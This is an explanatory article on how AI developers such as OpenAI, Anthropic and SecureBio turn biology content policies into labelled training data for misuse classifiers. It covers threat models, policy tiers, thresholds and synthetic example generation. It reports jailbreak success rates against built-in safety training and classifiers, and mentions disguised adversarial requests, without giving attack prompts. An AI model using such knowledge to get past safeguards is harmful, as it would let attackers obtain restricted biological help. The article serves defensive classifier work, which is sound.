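# How AI developers turn biological content policies into training data for misuse classifiers

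## What a biology policy and a misuse classifier each do

A biological content policy is an AI developer's written statement of which biology requests its models may answer freely, which they may answer only in general terms or for certain users, and which they must refuse. A misuse classifier is a second model, usually much smaller than the one that answers, that checks conversations and flags content the policy restricts. It takes in text and outputs a number. The policy is written in prose for people to read, so developers need several steps to turn it into a classifier, and at each step they settle questions that its wording left open. Most public information about this work, including nearly every figure, comes from the developers, mainly OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

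### Whom the policy guards against, and what it leaves open

Developers start from a threat model, an account of who might misuse a model and at which steps the model would make a difference. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document for a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run code, describes two groups. Novices might use a model to acquire or make a known biological threat, and experts might use one to create or modify a threat. Outside specialists raised the expert scenario while OpenAI was drawing up the threat model. Anthropic also worries about states. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a post about one of Anthropic's most capable models, cites a US intelligence assessment that several state actors probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

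How much biology a developer restricts depends heavily on what the model can do. In TIME's 2025 article *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company was trying to block the worst cases, such as a weapon that could cause a pandemic, rather than every possible misuse. Anthropic described the protections on that model, Claude Opus 4, as narrowly focused on certain weapons-related tasks. A year later it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and because a broad block let Anthropic release the model for other uses while it worked on a more precise one.

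Broad blocks on biological content obstruct legitimate work, because medicine and weapons draw on the same knowledge, which biologists call dual-use. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) lists the hoped-for benefits: better choice of drug candidates, better vaccines and treatments for rare diseases. The abilities needed for these, such as reasoning over biological data and guiding laboratory experiments, could also help someone recreate a biological threat. Anthropic gives two examples from medicine. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on toxic components of snake venom. Ordinary questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology are far more common than these professional ones and carry almost no risk.

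People with such questions noticed the Fable 5 block. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, users reported that benign requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task. OpenAI acknowledges on the page for its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its own standard safeguards can create high friction for legitimate researchers.

A policy usually sorts biology into tiers, typically open, dual-use and prohibited. OpenAI's policy has one category for weaponization and two for dual-use work, one higher-risk and one lower-risk. How a developer handles dual-use requests can depend on the user. Under a trusted access programme, a developer vets institutions and gives those it approves a less restricted model. OpenAI's programme allows approved users detailed answers on dual-use topics but blocks weaponization for everyone.

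### Three places of enforcement

Developers apply the policy in the model's own training, in classifiers that run around the model, and in the review of accounts.

The developer trains the model first. It collects requests paired with the answers it wants, including refusals, and fine-tunes the model to imitate them. People or another AI system then compare alternative answers, and the developer uses reinforcement learning to make the model favour the preferred kind. OpenAI trained its agent to refuse every request for weaponization help and never to give detailed, actionable assistance on dual-use topics, though the agent may still explain those topics at a high level. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI argues that a yes-or-no refusal boundary is poorly suited to dual-use fields, because the model can often answer such requests safely in general terms.

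Classifiers have fewer options, because they mostly decide whether text passes. An input classifier judges the user's request, before or while the model answers it. An output classifier judges the answer, often while the model is still writing. OpenAI checks all of the agent's traffic at several points in each turn, including user messages, calls to outside tools and the final answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks on Fable 5 also cover files, web search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. When a check fires, OpenAI withholds the response. On Fable 5, Anthropic usually passes the request to a less capable fallback model, currently Opus 5 for biology, and tells the user.

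Account review covers a longer period. OpenAI analyzed how an attacker might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus and concluded that the attacker would have to probe the model persistently for weeks or months. That gives reviewers time to act even if some harmful answers are not blocked. The company combines automated scanning with review by specialists in biological threats. It bans offenders, tries to stop them from returning under new accounts, and may notify the police in extreme cases.

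Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and includes biological misuse among seven areas of harm. According to Fox Business in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, the report contains five biology cases, all involving researchers whose advanced work had potential dual-use applications, and Anthropic banned the accounts after investigating. In such work, a single request is often weak evidence of misuse, and a pattern across many requests is stronger evidence. Finding patterns requires stored conversations, which Anthropic keeps for 30 days by default on its restricted Mythos models, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, also warns in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations*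 (2025) that developers will find it hard to define abusive patterns without invading privacy or flagging harmless research.

### Why a model that refuses still gets classifiers

Refusal training changes how a model behaves but leaves its underlying knowledge in place, as the Frontier Model Forum points out. People can get past this training with jailbreaks, which are prompts built to circumvent a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that jailbreak attempts succeeded 86% of the time against a Claude model that had only its built-in safety training, and 4.4% of the time once the company added its first generation of trained classifiers. The 86% applies to attempts designed to defeat the training, not to ordinary requests. Anthropic also ran the tests itself, on a system meant for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together,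 so the results do not isolate biology. Even so, the drop is large enough to explain why a developer would add classifiers to refusal training.

The first generation of these classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. By mid-2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum, every member company's safety framework mentioned refusal training and some form of input and output monitoring, but only some mentioned classifiers trained to do that monitoring.

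A separate classifier also lets a developer change what is blocked without retraining the main model. Anthropic did this with Fable 5, narrowing the biology block some weeks after launch. A developer can also use a separate classifier to sell one model under two sets of rules. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. The general public gets Fable, which has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas, and vetted organisations can apply for Mythos.

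Developers layer safeguards because each one is imperfect. The layers are meant to fail independently, so that one catches what another misses. This reasoning holds fairly well for jailbreaks but less well for mistakes in the policy. OpenAI used a single taxonomy of biological threats to train its model, build its monitors and select accounts for review. If that taxonomy leaves out a dangerous topic, all three layers can miss it. OpenAI lists incomplete policy coverage among the weaknesses an attacker might exploit.

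### Labels, scores and thresholds

A classifier learns from examples, each of which is a piece of text with a label, the category the classifier should assign to it. Developers use language models to write many of these texts, and call the results synthetic examples. During training, software adjusts the classifier to make its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The trained classifier gives new text a score, here between 0 and 1, that the developer reads as the probability that the text is restricted. The developer also picks a threshold, and the system blocks text that scores above it.

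A classifier makes a false positive when it flags harmless content and a false negative when it misses restricted content. Recall is the share of restricted content that the classifier flags, and precision is the share of flagged content that is restricted. The table shows the results of an imaginary classifier on 100 invented requests, 20 restricted and 80 harmless, at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Restricted, flagged | Restricted, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed | Recall | Precision |
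|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19 | 1 | 24 | 56 | 95% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 72 | 80% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 12 | 8 | 2 | 78 | 60% | 86% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags 24 requests, of which 16 are restricted, so precision is 16/24, or 67%. Recall is 16/20, or 80%. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches three more restricted requests but blocks sixteen more harmless ones. Only the threshold differs between rows. To miss fewer restricted requests and also block fewer harmless ones, the developer needs a better classifier, which usually means better training examples.

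Restricted requests are much rarer in real traffic than in this sample. Suppose 100,000 requests contain 10 restricted ones. At the middle threshold, the classifier would catch 8 of those but also flag about 10,000 harmless requests, so only about one flag in 1,250 would be correct. A false positive rate of 10% is therefore too high for deployment. Anthropic reports that a later version of its classifiers refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. At that rate, about 50 of the harmless requests in this example would be refused.

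Recall is much harder to measure after deployment, because nobody has labelled the requests that went through. Users complain about wrongful blocks, and Anthropic says their reports help it narrow the Fable safeguards, but someone who got restricted help has no reason to report it. User feedback therefore pushes towards looser blocking, and developers have to look for false negatives deliberately, using test sets and red teams (people they recruit to attack the system).

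### From graded prose to a single score

The main difficulty is that a policy is prose with graded categories and exceptions, while a trained classifier has only its examples to go on. A biologist who reads an exception for vaccine research can ask what it is for and apply it to a case its drafters didn't foresee. The classifier gets the exception only as a set of texts labeled "allowed". If that set is small or lopsided, the classifier may score new vaccine questions close to the restricted material they resemble. The Frontier Model Forum lists this among the limits of trained classifiers, which may misinterpret the written rules.

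Some of the facts a biology policy depends on are missing from the text of a request. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) focuses on grey-zone requests, whose harmfulness depends on who is asking and why. A vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker may send the same sentence. A classifier that receives only that sentence gives it the same score both times, and no threshold or amount of extra training data will distinguish the two senders. The paper proposes verifying users, which is also the idea behind trusted access.

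A single score also hides the differences between tiers. On Fable 5, the classifier blocks clearly harmful content, dual-use content, and a safety margin of material that is very probably harmless but close to the line. For the general public, it does not need to distinguish clearly harmful content from dual-use content, because it blocks both. It does need to for an approved laboratory that is allowed detailed dual-use answers but no help with weapons, and a score trained only to separate "allowed" from "blocked" gives little basis for that distinction.

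In outline, specialists first break the policy into short rules that name permitted and restricted content. Anthropic calls its list of rules a constitution (a different document from the one that sets out Claude's character). One published example allows help with college chemistry homework and prohibits help with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons agents. Language models write labelled examples from the rules, and the developer trains a classifier on them, tests it and sets a threshold. The developer later returns to the rules in response to complaints, attacks or a change of policy. Anthropic repeated this process for the Fable 5 update of August 2026. It rewrote the constitution to add detailed exceptions for benign uses, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked the result. Anthropic says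 that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its testing, but it says only that the new classifier still generally triggers on restricted content.

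## How policy text is written as rules that can be labelled

A rule is ready for labelling when people who apply it to the same text usually choose the same category. Most policy language is too vague for this at first. The aim of "do not help with biological weapons" is clear, but a labeller cannot tell from it whether answering a question about growing viruses counts as help. Developers therefore work out how an attack might unfold and at which steps a model could help, and write their categories around those steps.

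### From threat model to categories

OpenAI described this work in the system card for ChatGPT agent. The company first asked what harms a model with strong biological abilities might lead to, in what scenarios, and what route an attacker would take to a weapon. It then asked which steps the attacker would have to complete, how AI would help with them, which weaknesses in OpenAI's own systems the attacker might exploit, and how the company could address those weaknesses. Specialists in biosecurity, virology and computational biology helped refine the answers.

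The scenarios differed in the attacker's motives, resources and skills, and in the biological agent involved. OpenAI focused on scenarios that were plausible given current science, gave AI a central role, led to significant harm and offered lessons for other cases. This exercise produced the novice and expert pathways. Only help for novices counts towards the "High" capability threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from its models, but the company built safeguards against both.

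For its analysis of a respiratory virus, OpenAI drew up a map of dozens of techniques, arranged by the stage of an attack, and outside experts checked it. OpenAI calls a step critical if it meets three conditions:

- an attacker who fails at it is slowed down significantly or gives up;
- different kinds of attackers, such as states, terrorist groups and individuals acting alone, commonly go through it;
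- AI plays a central part in completing it, for example by answering questions, interpreting images or writing code.

Semi-critical steps are common ones where AI helps but which some attackers could do without.

These conditions base the policy on what a model can contribute. If the obstacle to a step is equipment rather than knowledge, a content policy may have little to restrict, even when the step is essential to an attack. The policy can still restrict help with obtaining equipment or materials. In June 2025 OpenAI noted that access to laboratories and sensitive materials remains a barrier to misuse, though not an absolute one.

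The card does not include the map or name the critical steps, because OpenAI keeps details that attackers could use out of its public summary. Outsiders therefore cannot check how well the published categories cover those steps, or how well a map made for one respiratory virus applies to bacteria, toxins and crop diseases.

### OpenAI's three definitions

OpenAI wrote a taxonomy of biological content based on the threat model. It has published what it calls the most important parts, and the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeated them word for word a month later.

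| Category | What it covers | What the labeller has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weaponization | Types of help that OpenAI associates with real weapons processes | Whether this type of help is likely to have any legitimate use |
| High-risk dual-use biology | Help with designing, modifying, growing, stabilizing or deploying a self-replicating biological agent | Whether the help gives meaningful uplift |
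| Low-risk dual-use biology | General scientific explanations and overviews | Whether the text would directly equip someone to run experiments, do computational research or acquire materials |

OpenAI's examples of weaponization include help evading the screening of DNA orders. Companies that make DNA on request check what their customers order, and OpenAI has decided that almost nobody has a good reason to want help getting past the check. Because OpenAI made that decision for the whole type of request, a labeller only has to recognise the type. A screening company that wants to test its own system does have a good reason to ask, but it will still get a refusal, even with trusted access.

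High-risk dual-use is harder to label. The definition includes work on vaccines and medicines, so an honest purpose does not take a request out of the category. The label depends on uplift, the ability a person gains from the model beyond what they would have had without it, but OpenAI does not say how much uplift is "meaningful". Uplift also varies by reader, since an explanation that adds nothing for a virologist may help a novice a lot.

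*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the Anthropic paper that introduced classifiers trained from written rules, argues that a model must meet three conditions to give a non-expert significant uplift. It must be reliably accurate, because a non-expert cannot check its claims. It must help with the great majority of the questions the person needs answered. Its answers must also be detailed and specific, and go beyond general knowledge. A labeller who sees a single answer can judge how detailed it is, but needs expertise to tell whether it is correct, and cannot tell whether the model would have helped with the rest of the project.

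The low-risk definition depends on what a text would let someone do, so overviews are easy to classify, but ordinary laboratory help is harder. If a student asks why a PCR, the standard method for copying DNA, has failed, a useful answer helps the student run an experiment and so does not fit the low-risk definition. It probably belongs outside the taxonomy, and OpenAI's monitoring allows for answers that fit none of the categories. But a "self-replicating biological agent", read literally, could be any bacterium, including the harmless strains that teaching laboratories grow every week. The published wording leaves such cases unclear, so OpenAI presumably settles them in internal guidance.

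### Anthropic's paired lists

Anthropic's constitutions instead have one list of harmful categories and one of harmless categories. Sharma and colleagues point out that anyone who reads such lists can see what the classifier should do.

The paper's example concerns chemical weapons. Its main rule for harmful content covers the acquisition, production, formulation, and weaponization and delivery of chemicals in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty's most tightly controlled group. A labeller can therefore look first for a listed chemical and then for a listed activity. Another rule covers ways around official controls, such as export rules and suppliers' checks on customers, and applies to Schedule 2 chemicals as well.

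The harmless list is much longer and more mundane. Its chemistry topics include common medicines, household products, school lessons and cooking. Many other entries are unrelated to chemistry, from gardening advice to study techniques. The list even includes crimes such as phishing and counterfeiting, because this classifier is meant to detect only chemical weapons content, and a developer has to deal with fraud by other means. Anyone who reuses the labels for another purpose needs to know that "harmless" in such a list means "outside this classifier's scope".

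Most of the harmless chemistry is also far from anything restricted, such as school chemistry, which is easy to tell apart from weapons production. Entries closer to the boundary, such as research on treatments for nerve agent poisoning, would better show what the policy restricts.

Biology fits this form less well than chemistry. A Schedule 1 chemical has a fixed structure and few peaceful uses. Organisms mutate and researchers modify them, so a modified version of a harmless virus may not appear on any official list, but vaccine makers routinely grow pathogens that do. If Anthropic just replaced the chemicals with pathogens, the rule would miss some dangerous work and restrict a good deal of medicine. That may be why the company's August 2026 revision of its biology constitution for Fable 5 consisted largely of detailed exceptions.

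Sharma and colleagues print only the chemical constitution and leave out some details of the system for security reasons. Neither their paper nor OpenAI's two system cards contain a complete set of biology rules. Readers have to infer what a full biology constitution would look like from OpenAI's three short definitions for biology and Anthropic's longer lists for chemistry.

### BioTIER's three sets

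SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, has tried to write categories that any developer could use. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 542 prompts, all written by specialists, and the taxonomy behind it. SecureBio's shorter account for general readers, *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, describes the work as a step towards a standard definition of high-risk biology.

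The taxonomy has three sets. Catastrophe Avoidance covers a very narrow range of the most dangerous topics, such as obtaining live high-risk pathogens and bypassing DNA screening. Marshall and colleagues recommend that developers remove this material from training data and that models refuse to provide it to anyone except researchers checking whether the removal worked. Biomedical DURC covers research methods with notable potential for misuse, which models should discuss only with verified scientists whose institutions oversee their work. Related Biology covers everything models should always answer.

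DURC stands for "dual use research of concern", a term from the oversight of scientific research. The words "of concern" limit the term to dual-use research whose misuse could do serious harm. Institutions may have to review such research before it goes ahead, but the term does not imply that the research is improper. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses BioTIER to assess a language model, describes the DURC set as "legitimate but exploitable research". It still treats refusal as the correct response to these prompts because it applies the policy for general users. The correct response to the same prompt would be different for a vetted laboratory, so the category describes the content and a separate access rule determines the response.

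Marshall and colleagues divide each set into themes, and each theme into categories that describe particular mechanisms, methods or areas of knowledge. Catastrophe Avoidance has 17 themes, Biomedical DURC 12 and Related Biology 24. Ten of the Related Biology themes are "close to boundary", meaning they cover harmless questions about risky subjects, such as how epidemics spread, how vaccines work and what laboratory safety rules require. These themes describe the permitted questions that labellers are most likely to misjudge, which Anthropic's published chemistry list mostly does not do.

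BioTIER's sets resemble OpenAI's three categories, with one level for nobody, one for vetted researchers and one for everyone, but the two schemes place some topics at different levels. BioTIER's Catastrophe Avoidance set includes themes on how viruses enter cells, how pathogens escape immunity and how to assess pandemic potential, all of which have uses in public health. Detailed help with much of this would probably count as high-risk dual-use under OpenAI's wording, so an approved laboratory could get it, whereas BioTIER recommends refusing it even to that laboratory.

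The two schemes also differ on toxins. BioTIER includes toxin engineering as a theme under Biomedical DURC, whereas OpenAI's high-risk category covers self-replicating agents, which excludes toxins. OpenAI may cover toxins in its chemical policy or in unpublished parts of its taxonomy.

Agreement between the schemes is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people contributed to both. SecureBio's experts helped review OpenAI's threat model. Several AI companies also helped fund BioTIER's development, although Marshall and colleagues state that funders had no role in the taxonomy or the prompts.

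The main argument for a shared definition is that people can easily switch models. Someone refused by one developer's model can ask another's, and the 52 models that Marshall and colleagues tested refused between 6% and 96% of the restricted prompts. A common minimum would make switching less useful. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge the main objection, that identical rules could leave every developer with the same blind spots, and propose periodic revision and more varied adversarial testing. Those would help, but a topic that the original drafters overlooked may stay overlooked for some time if every developer has adopted their list.

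### What is known about other developers' categories

Marshall and colleagues summarise Google DeepMind's safety reports, which place Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below the company's critical capability level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Gemini 3 Pro did reach an earlier alert threshold, and Google took precautionary measures for both models. A capability level reflects how dangerous a company thinks its model could be, but does not identify which biology topics the company's filters restrict.

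Outside testing gives some indirect evidence of company policies. When Marshall and colleagues first tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, in spring 2026, none of its refusals came from the API. By July almost all of them did, which suggests that Google had added a separate filter. The BioTIER paper also covers models from xAI and Meta, but again only their behaviour. Results like these show which prompts a system refuses, so a reader can guess at the policy but cannot recover its wording or learn how the company treats exceptions.

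OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests when the company has flagged a user as potentially high-risk. The boundary between permitted and restricted dual-use biology can therefore differ between users, even on the public version of a model.

### What makes a rule easy or hard to label

All three schemes use the same few features: the agent involved, the kind of act, the level of detail and the purpose. Some of these features are easier to label than others.

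Rules about named agents are the easiest to label. If a rule refers to an official list, a labeller can look the name up, and two labellers will nearly always agree. BioTIER tags every prompt that concerns a "select agent", broadly a pathogen or toxin that the US government regulates especially strictly, so that developers can connect their policies to existing law. But the name alone is little guide to how dangerous a request is. By Marshall and colleagues' counts, 82 of the 249 Catastrophe Avoidance prompts (33%) concern a select agent, compared with 92 of the 149 prompts (62%) in the less dangerous Biomedical DURC set. Some Catastrophe Avoidance prompts concern methods that apply to many organisms. A harmless request can also name a dangerous agent, as when a school question about the history of smallpox names one of the most tightly controlled viruses.

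Rules based on the type of act catch more of what matters, but labellers need to know some biology to apply them. They work best when people almost never have an innocent reason for the act. For example, BioTIER puts questions about the gene synthesis industry and its compliance rules in Related Biology, and questions about evading the industry's screening in Catastrophe Avoidance. Growing a virus is a much less useful category by itself, because vaccine makers and attackers both do it.

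For acts like that, the rule has to rely on level of detail, which has no natural cut-off. For example, BioTIER leaves the political and diplomatic history of biological weapons open to everyone but puts technical records of past programmes under Catastrophe Avoidance. A labeller has to decide where a historical account becomes detailed enough to count as a technical record.

Marshall and colleagues had a language model score each prompt's level of detail three times on a five-level scale, then averaged the scores. They did this to check the variety of their prompts, not to sort them into sets. An average above 3.5 counted as high and one from 2 to 3.5 as medium. Scores of 3, 4 and 4 average 3.67, which is high, while scores of 3, 3 and 4 average 3.33, which is medium. A cut-off makes the labels consistent in form, but one small difference of judgement can still change the category of a prompt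 near it. Sharma and colleagues met a related problem when they graded answers with checklists, which sometimes failed to separate general information from specific, actionable content.

Detail is also mainly a property of answers. A one-line question about how a virus spreads could be answered with a textbook paragraph or a research protocol, so the level of detail cannot be judged from the question. OpenAI's training for GPT-5 reflects this by focusing more on whether the answer is safe than on classifying the user's intent. Even in answers, detail alone does not justify a restriction. Some of BioTIER's permitted prompts on standard laboratory techniques are highly detailed and practical, and models should answer them in full because the techniques carry little risk. A rule based on detail therefore also needs a condition about the agent or the act.

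Purpose is the hardest feature to label because the text of a request may not reveal it. OpenAI avoids this problem in its weaponization category by considering whether a type of help has legitimate uses in general, which specialists can decide in advance. When the decision depends on an individual user's purpose, developers have to rely on trusted access or account review.

BioTIER has separate labels for several of these features of each prompt, including the agent, the theme, the level of detail and the apparent skill of the person asking. A developer could use the labels to let verified scientists get answers on Biomedical DURC except where a select agent is involved, and later drop that exception without relabelling the prompts. Some cases are still hard to judge even with separate labels. Specialists reviewed every prompt in three rounds and had to reach consensus on each, but Marshall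 and colleagues still expect some disputes over where the risk thresholds lie.

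## Generating labelled examples from the rules

A constitution lists its topics in a page or two, but training a classifier takes many thousands of texts on those topics. Real conversations are a poor source because restricted biology requests are rare and unsorted, and a newly written rule has no past examples. Developers therefore have language models write the texts. Sharma and colleagues give the fullest public account of this process. They built one set of classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together and another for chemical weapons alone, and most of their published detail concerns the chemical set.

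### From a rule to a set of examples

A helpful-only model writes most of the examples, because an ordinary model would refuse to produce many of the restricted texts. The developer gives the helpful-only model the constitution and prompts it to write queries that cover the categories on both the harmful and harmless lists.

A model given a broad instruction tends to produce the same few typical cases, according to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Astroware AI's technical report on a classifier whose weights anyone can download. To cover each category more fully, Astroware split its rules into 2,940 subcategories and, for many of them, requested queries in several forms, such as direct or hypothetical questions, and at several levels of detail. Its engineers can then count the examples in each combination and generate more where there are too few.

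The helpful-only model next answers the queries. For each query it writes both harmful and harmless answers, whichever list the query came from.

Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses, so another language model, prompted to recognise refusals, filters them out. A refusal left in the data under the label "restricted" teaches the classifier to flag polite refusals. Sharma and colleagues call this filtering crucial and advise developers to remove off-topic answers as well.

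Developers then use software and language models to create variations of the remaining examples by translating or paraphrasing the texts, changing the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), or combining several of these changes. The changes are meant to preserve the meaning, so each variation keeps the label of its original. Developers also add adversarial examples, which are disguised restricted requests, so that the classifier learns to recognise them.

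The last component is a benign pool, a fixed set of harmless queries and answers that were not generated from any rule. It reduces false positives on ordinary requests that the constitution's drafters did not anticipate. According to Sharma and colleagues' announcement of the work, a contractor produced the queries in Anthropic's pool. Anthropic did not take the pool from Claude users' conversations.

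In a hypothetical case, 100 queries for each of three rules make 300 queries, and one harmful and one harmless answer to each query make 600 answers. If the filter removes 30 refusals, 570 answers remain. Adding four variations of each answer brings the total to 2,850. An answer that had the wrong label before this step becomes five mislabelled examples.

### Where each label comes from

Each example gets its label from the rule and instruction used to generate it, so nobody reads and sorts the finished texts. If the developer asked for a harmless answer, the answer is labelled harmless. Labelling therefore takes almost no human effort, whereas BioTIER's prompts were written by hand.

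The table shows how the steps apply to three topic-level rules under a policy that denies the general public detailed dual-use help. The topics and descriptions are illustrative and do not come from any developer's data.

| Step | Permitted: how vaccines work | Dual-use: growing a virus for vaccine production | Prohibited: evading the screening of DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | A student's or patient's question. Allowed | A request for laboratory help. Restricted | A request for ways around the checks. Restricted |
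| Harmless answer | A general explanation. Allowed | An overview of how manufacturers make vaccines. Allowed | An account of why companies screen orders. Allowed |
| Harmful answer | An answer that strays into restricted detail. Restricted | Detailed practical help. Restricted | Advice on avoiding the checks. Restricted |
| Refusal filter | Drops an answer that only tells the person to see a doctor | Drops an answer that declines on safety grounds | Drops an answer that declines and cites the law |
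| Variation | The same question in simpler words. Label unchanged | The same request in another language. Label unchanged | The same request in more formal wording. Label unchanged |

A query and its answer can carry different labels because one classifier judges the query and the other judges the answer. If someone asks for ways around DNA screening and receives an explanation of why screening exists, the query is restricted but the answer is allowed. Conversely, an innocent question about vaccines may draw an answer that contains restricted information. The output classifier that Sharma and colleagues built takes only the answer as input, so its training labels have to depend on the answer alone.

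Writing both an allowed and a restricted answer to the same query also forces the classifier to use the content of the answers, because their topic is the same. If every training text about growing viruses were restricted, the classifier could simply learn to flag the topic.

The dual-use and prohibited columns end up with identical labels. A developer who also wants to use the same examples for a classifier that serves vetted laboratories has to record each example's tier with its label from the start.

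Inherited labels are correct only if the model wrote what the instruction asked for. It may produce a bland text when the developer wanted a harmful one, or put too much detail into a text that is supposed to be harmless. For a related reason, Sharma and colleagues left one source of machine-generated examples out of the training data for their chemical classifiers. Its examples labelled benign were so similar to the harmful categories that they added noise.

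*HaloGuard 1.0* describes several checks for such errors. A language model compares each text with the rule behind it and rewrites any that have drifted from it. Another check rejects or rewrites examples that are meant to be harmless but contain usable instructions. Astroware also has a model justify an example's label and flags the example if the model cannot. The engineers log what they reject, and if they find that the harmless examples for one rule often contain such instructions, they suspect that the rule or the prompt built on it is badly written.

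Translation can also make a label wrong. If a translator model softens a harmful request until it is harmless, the translation still carries the label "harmful". Astroware therefore uses a second model to check that translated harmful requests still ask for the same thing. It skips this check for harmless texts, which stay harmless when softened. In an early version, a translator model refused in Swahili, and the refusal entered the data as a harmless example because the filter recognised only English refusals. In a trial with Amharic, a checking model wrongly rejected 29 of 30 harmful translations that another automatic check and a manual review had found accurate, and Astroware switched off the check for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

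Some indirect evidence suggests that inherited labels are good enough. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares the pipeline's "hard" yes-or-no labels with "soft" labels, which are scores from an already trained classifier for the same texts. A borderline example can therefore get an intermediate soft label. Small classifiers trained on either kind performed about equally well. However, the classifier that produced the soft labels was presumably trained on inherited labels itself, so both kinds may contain the same mistakes.

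### Why the harmless list matters so much

Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers with and without the examples generated from the harmless list, keeping the benign pool in both versions. Adding these examples improved robustness, the share of attacks that the classifiers stop, by more than 40%.

Harmless examples help a classifier catch harmful text. According to Sharma and colleagues, this is probably because they let the developer lower the threshold, the score above which the system refuses a query. Developers set the threshold so that the system refuses few harmless queries, but a classifier that has seen too little harmless chemistry gives ordinary chemistry questions high scores. If those questions score up to 0.7 instead of 0.3, the threshold has to be above 0.7, and a restricted text that scores 0.6 gets through. With better harmless examples, the ordinary questions score lower,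 and the developer can lower the threshold without refusing more of them.

The benign pool did not make up for the missing list, because a general collection of harmless text contains few questions close to chemical weapons, and those are the questions that require a higher threshold.

Sharma and colleagues also divided the harmless list into three groups (harmless chemistry, harmful requests that have nothing to do with chemistry, and harmless requests on other subjects) and removed one group at a time. Performance fell clearly whichever group they left out, especially for the output classifier. No single group mattered most for both classifiers.

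This result makes sense because the classifier should flag only text that is both about chemistry and harmful. Without the harmless chemistry, it could learn to flag all chemistry. It could also learn to flag anything that sounds criminal if the training data had no harmful requests on other subjects, such as fraud or hacking. The third group provides examples of what most conversations look like.

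Several entries in the harmless list also use words from the harmful list in innocent senses. The harmful list covers purifying and concentrating chemicals, scaling up production and developing systems for releasing a weapon. The harmless list includes purifying natural gas, increasing one's concentration at work, scaling up agriculture and developing release systems for a computer program. These entries look like an attempt to stop the classifier from reacting to single words, though Sharma and colleagues do not comment on them.

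Both experiments used the chemical constitution and measured resistance to disguised requests, so the 40% figure cannot be applied to biology. The effect may well be larger there, because more legitimate work resembles restricted work in biology than in chemistry, and a classifier trained without examples of that legitimate work has more chances to misclassify it. In preliminary work, Sharma and colleagues also reduced false positives by adding harmless categories that an earlier version had refused too often and then retraining. Anthropic later took much the same approach in its revision for Fable 5.

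### More data and more variation

Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Claude model, on different-sized subsets of the training data. They held the share of harmless queries refused at a fixed limit and measured how many attacks each classifier caught. Classifiers trained on more data caught substantially more attacks.

They ran a similar test on the number of kinds of variation, using a quarter of the training text. Adding more kinds generally helped, though not at every step. A developer can therefore benefit from rewording existing examples in new ways, which takes much less work than drafting new rules.

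The benefit of more data depends on what is being trained. *Constitutional Classifiers++* also covers linear probes, which are very small classifiers that take the main model's internal activity as input instead of the text. Anthropic trained its probe on about 25% of the available conversations and found that using more did not improve it. The probe may stop improving this early because it has far fewer parameters than a full language model, which can keep learning finer distinctions.

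Adding data can also make a classifier worse if it upsets the balance of the training set. When Astroware first added translations without limits, translated harmless texts made up about two-thirds of the collection, and the classifier caught fewer harmful requests in English. The company then limited each language other than English to eight examples per subcategory and protected the English originals from deletion. In the released data, 35% of the examples are harmful.

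### HaloGuard's paired examples

HaloGuard applies Anthropic's method to a much wider range of subjects. Its constitution has 46 parts. Of these, 29 describe harmful areas, including biological weapons, and the other 17 cover everyday subjects from cooking to programming. Astroware used this constitution to produce about 1.26 million examples and trained two classifiers on them, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. Both classify only the user's request.

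Astroware differs from Anthropic's published pipeline mainly in that it pairs its examples systematically. For every harmful subcategory, a rule describes a harmless counterpart with the same topic and much of the same vocabulary. The counterpart takes one of nine legitimate angles, including law, history, statistics, journalism and clinical practice, and refers to real statutes, cases or agencies. Software stops the build if a counterpart is missing. A separate check with a search engine corrected errors in about 3% of the references.

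Developers could use such pairs in a biology policy to separate questions about evading DNA screening from questions about the laws on screening. Both contain the same words, so a classifier that relies on the words alone will get one of them wrong.

Astroware's paired examples differ in detail as well as intent, because each harmless counterpart includes an explicit instruction to leave out operational detail. Astroware nevertheless describes the pairs as identical except for the user's intent. Neither side represents a vaccine researcher who needs a detailed protocol, so the pairs leave out the hardest cases in the dual-use tier, where legitimate requests are often the most detailed. The pairs also depend on the purpose stated in the text, and anyone can claim a harmless one.

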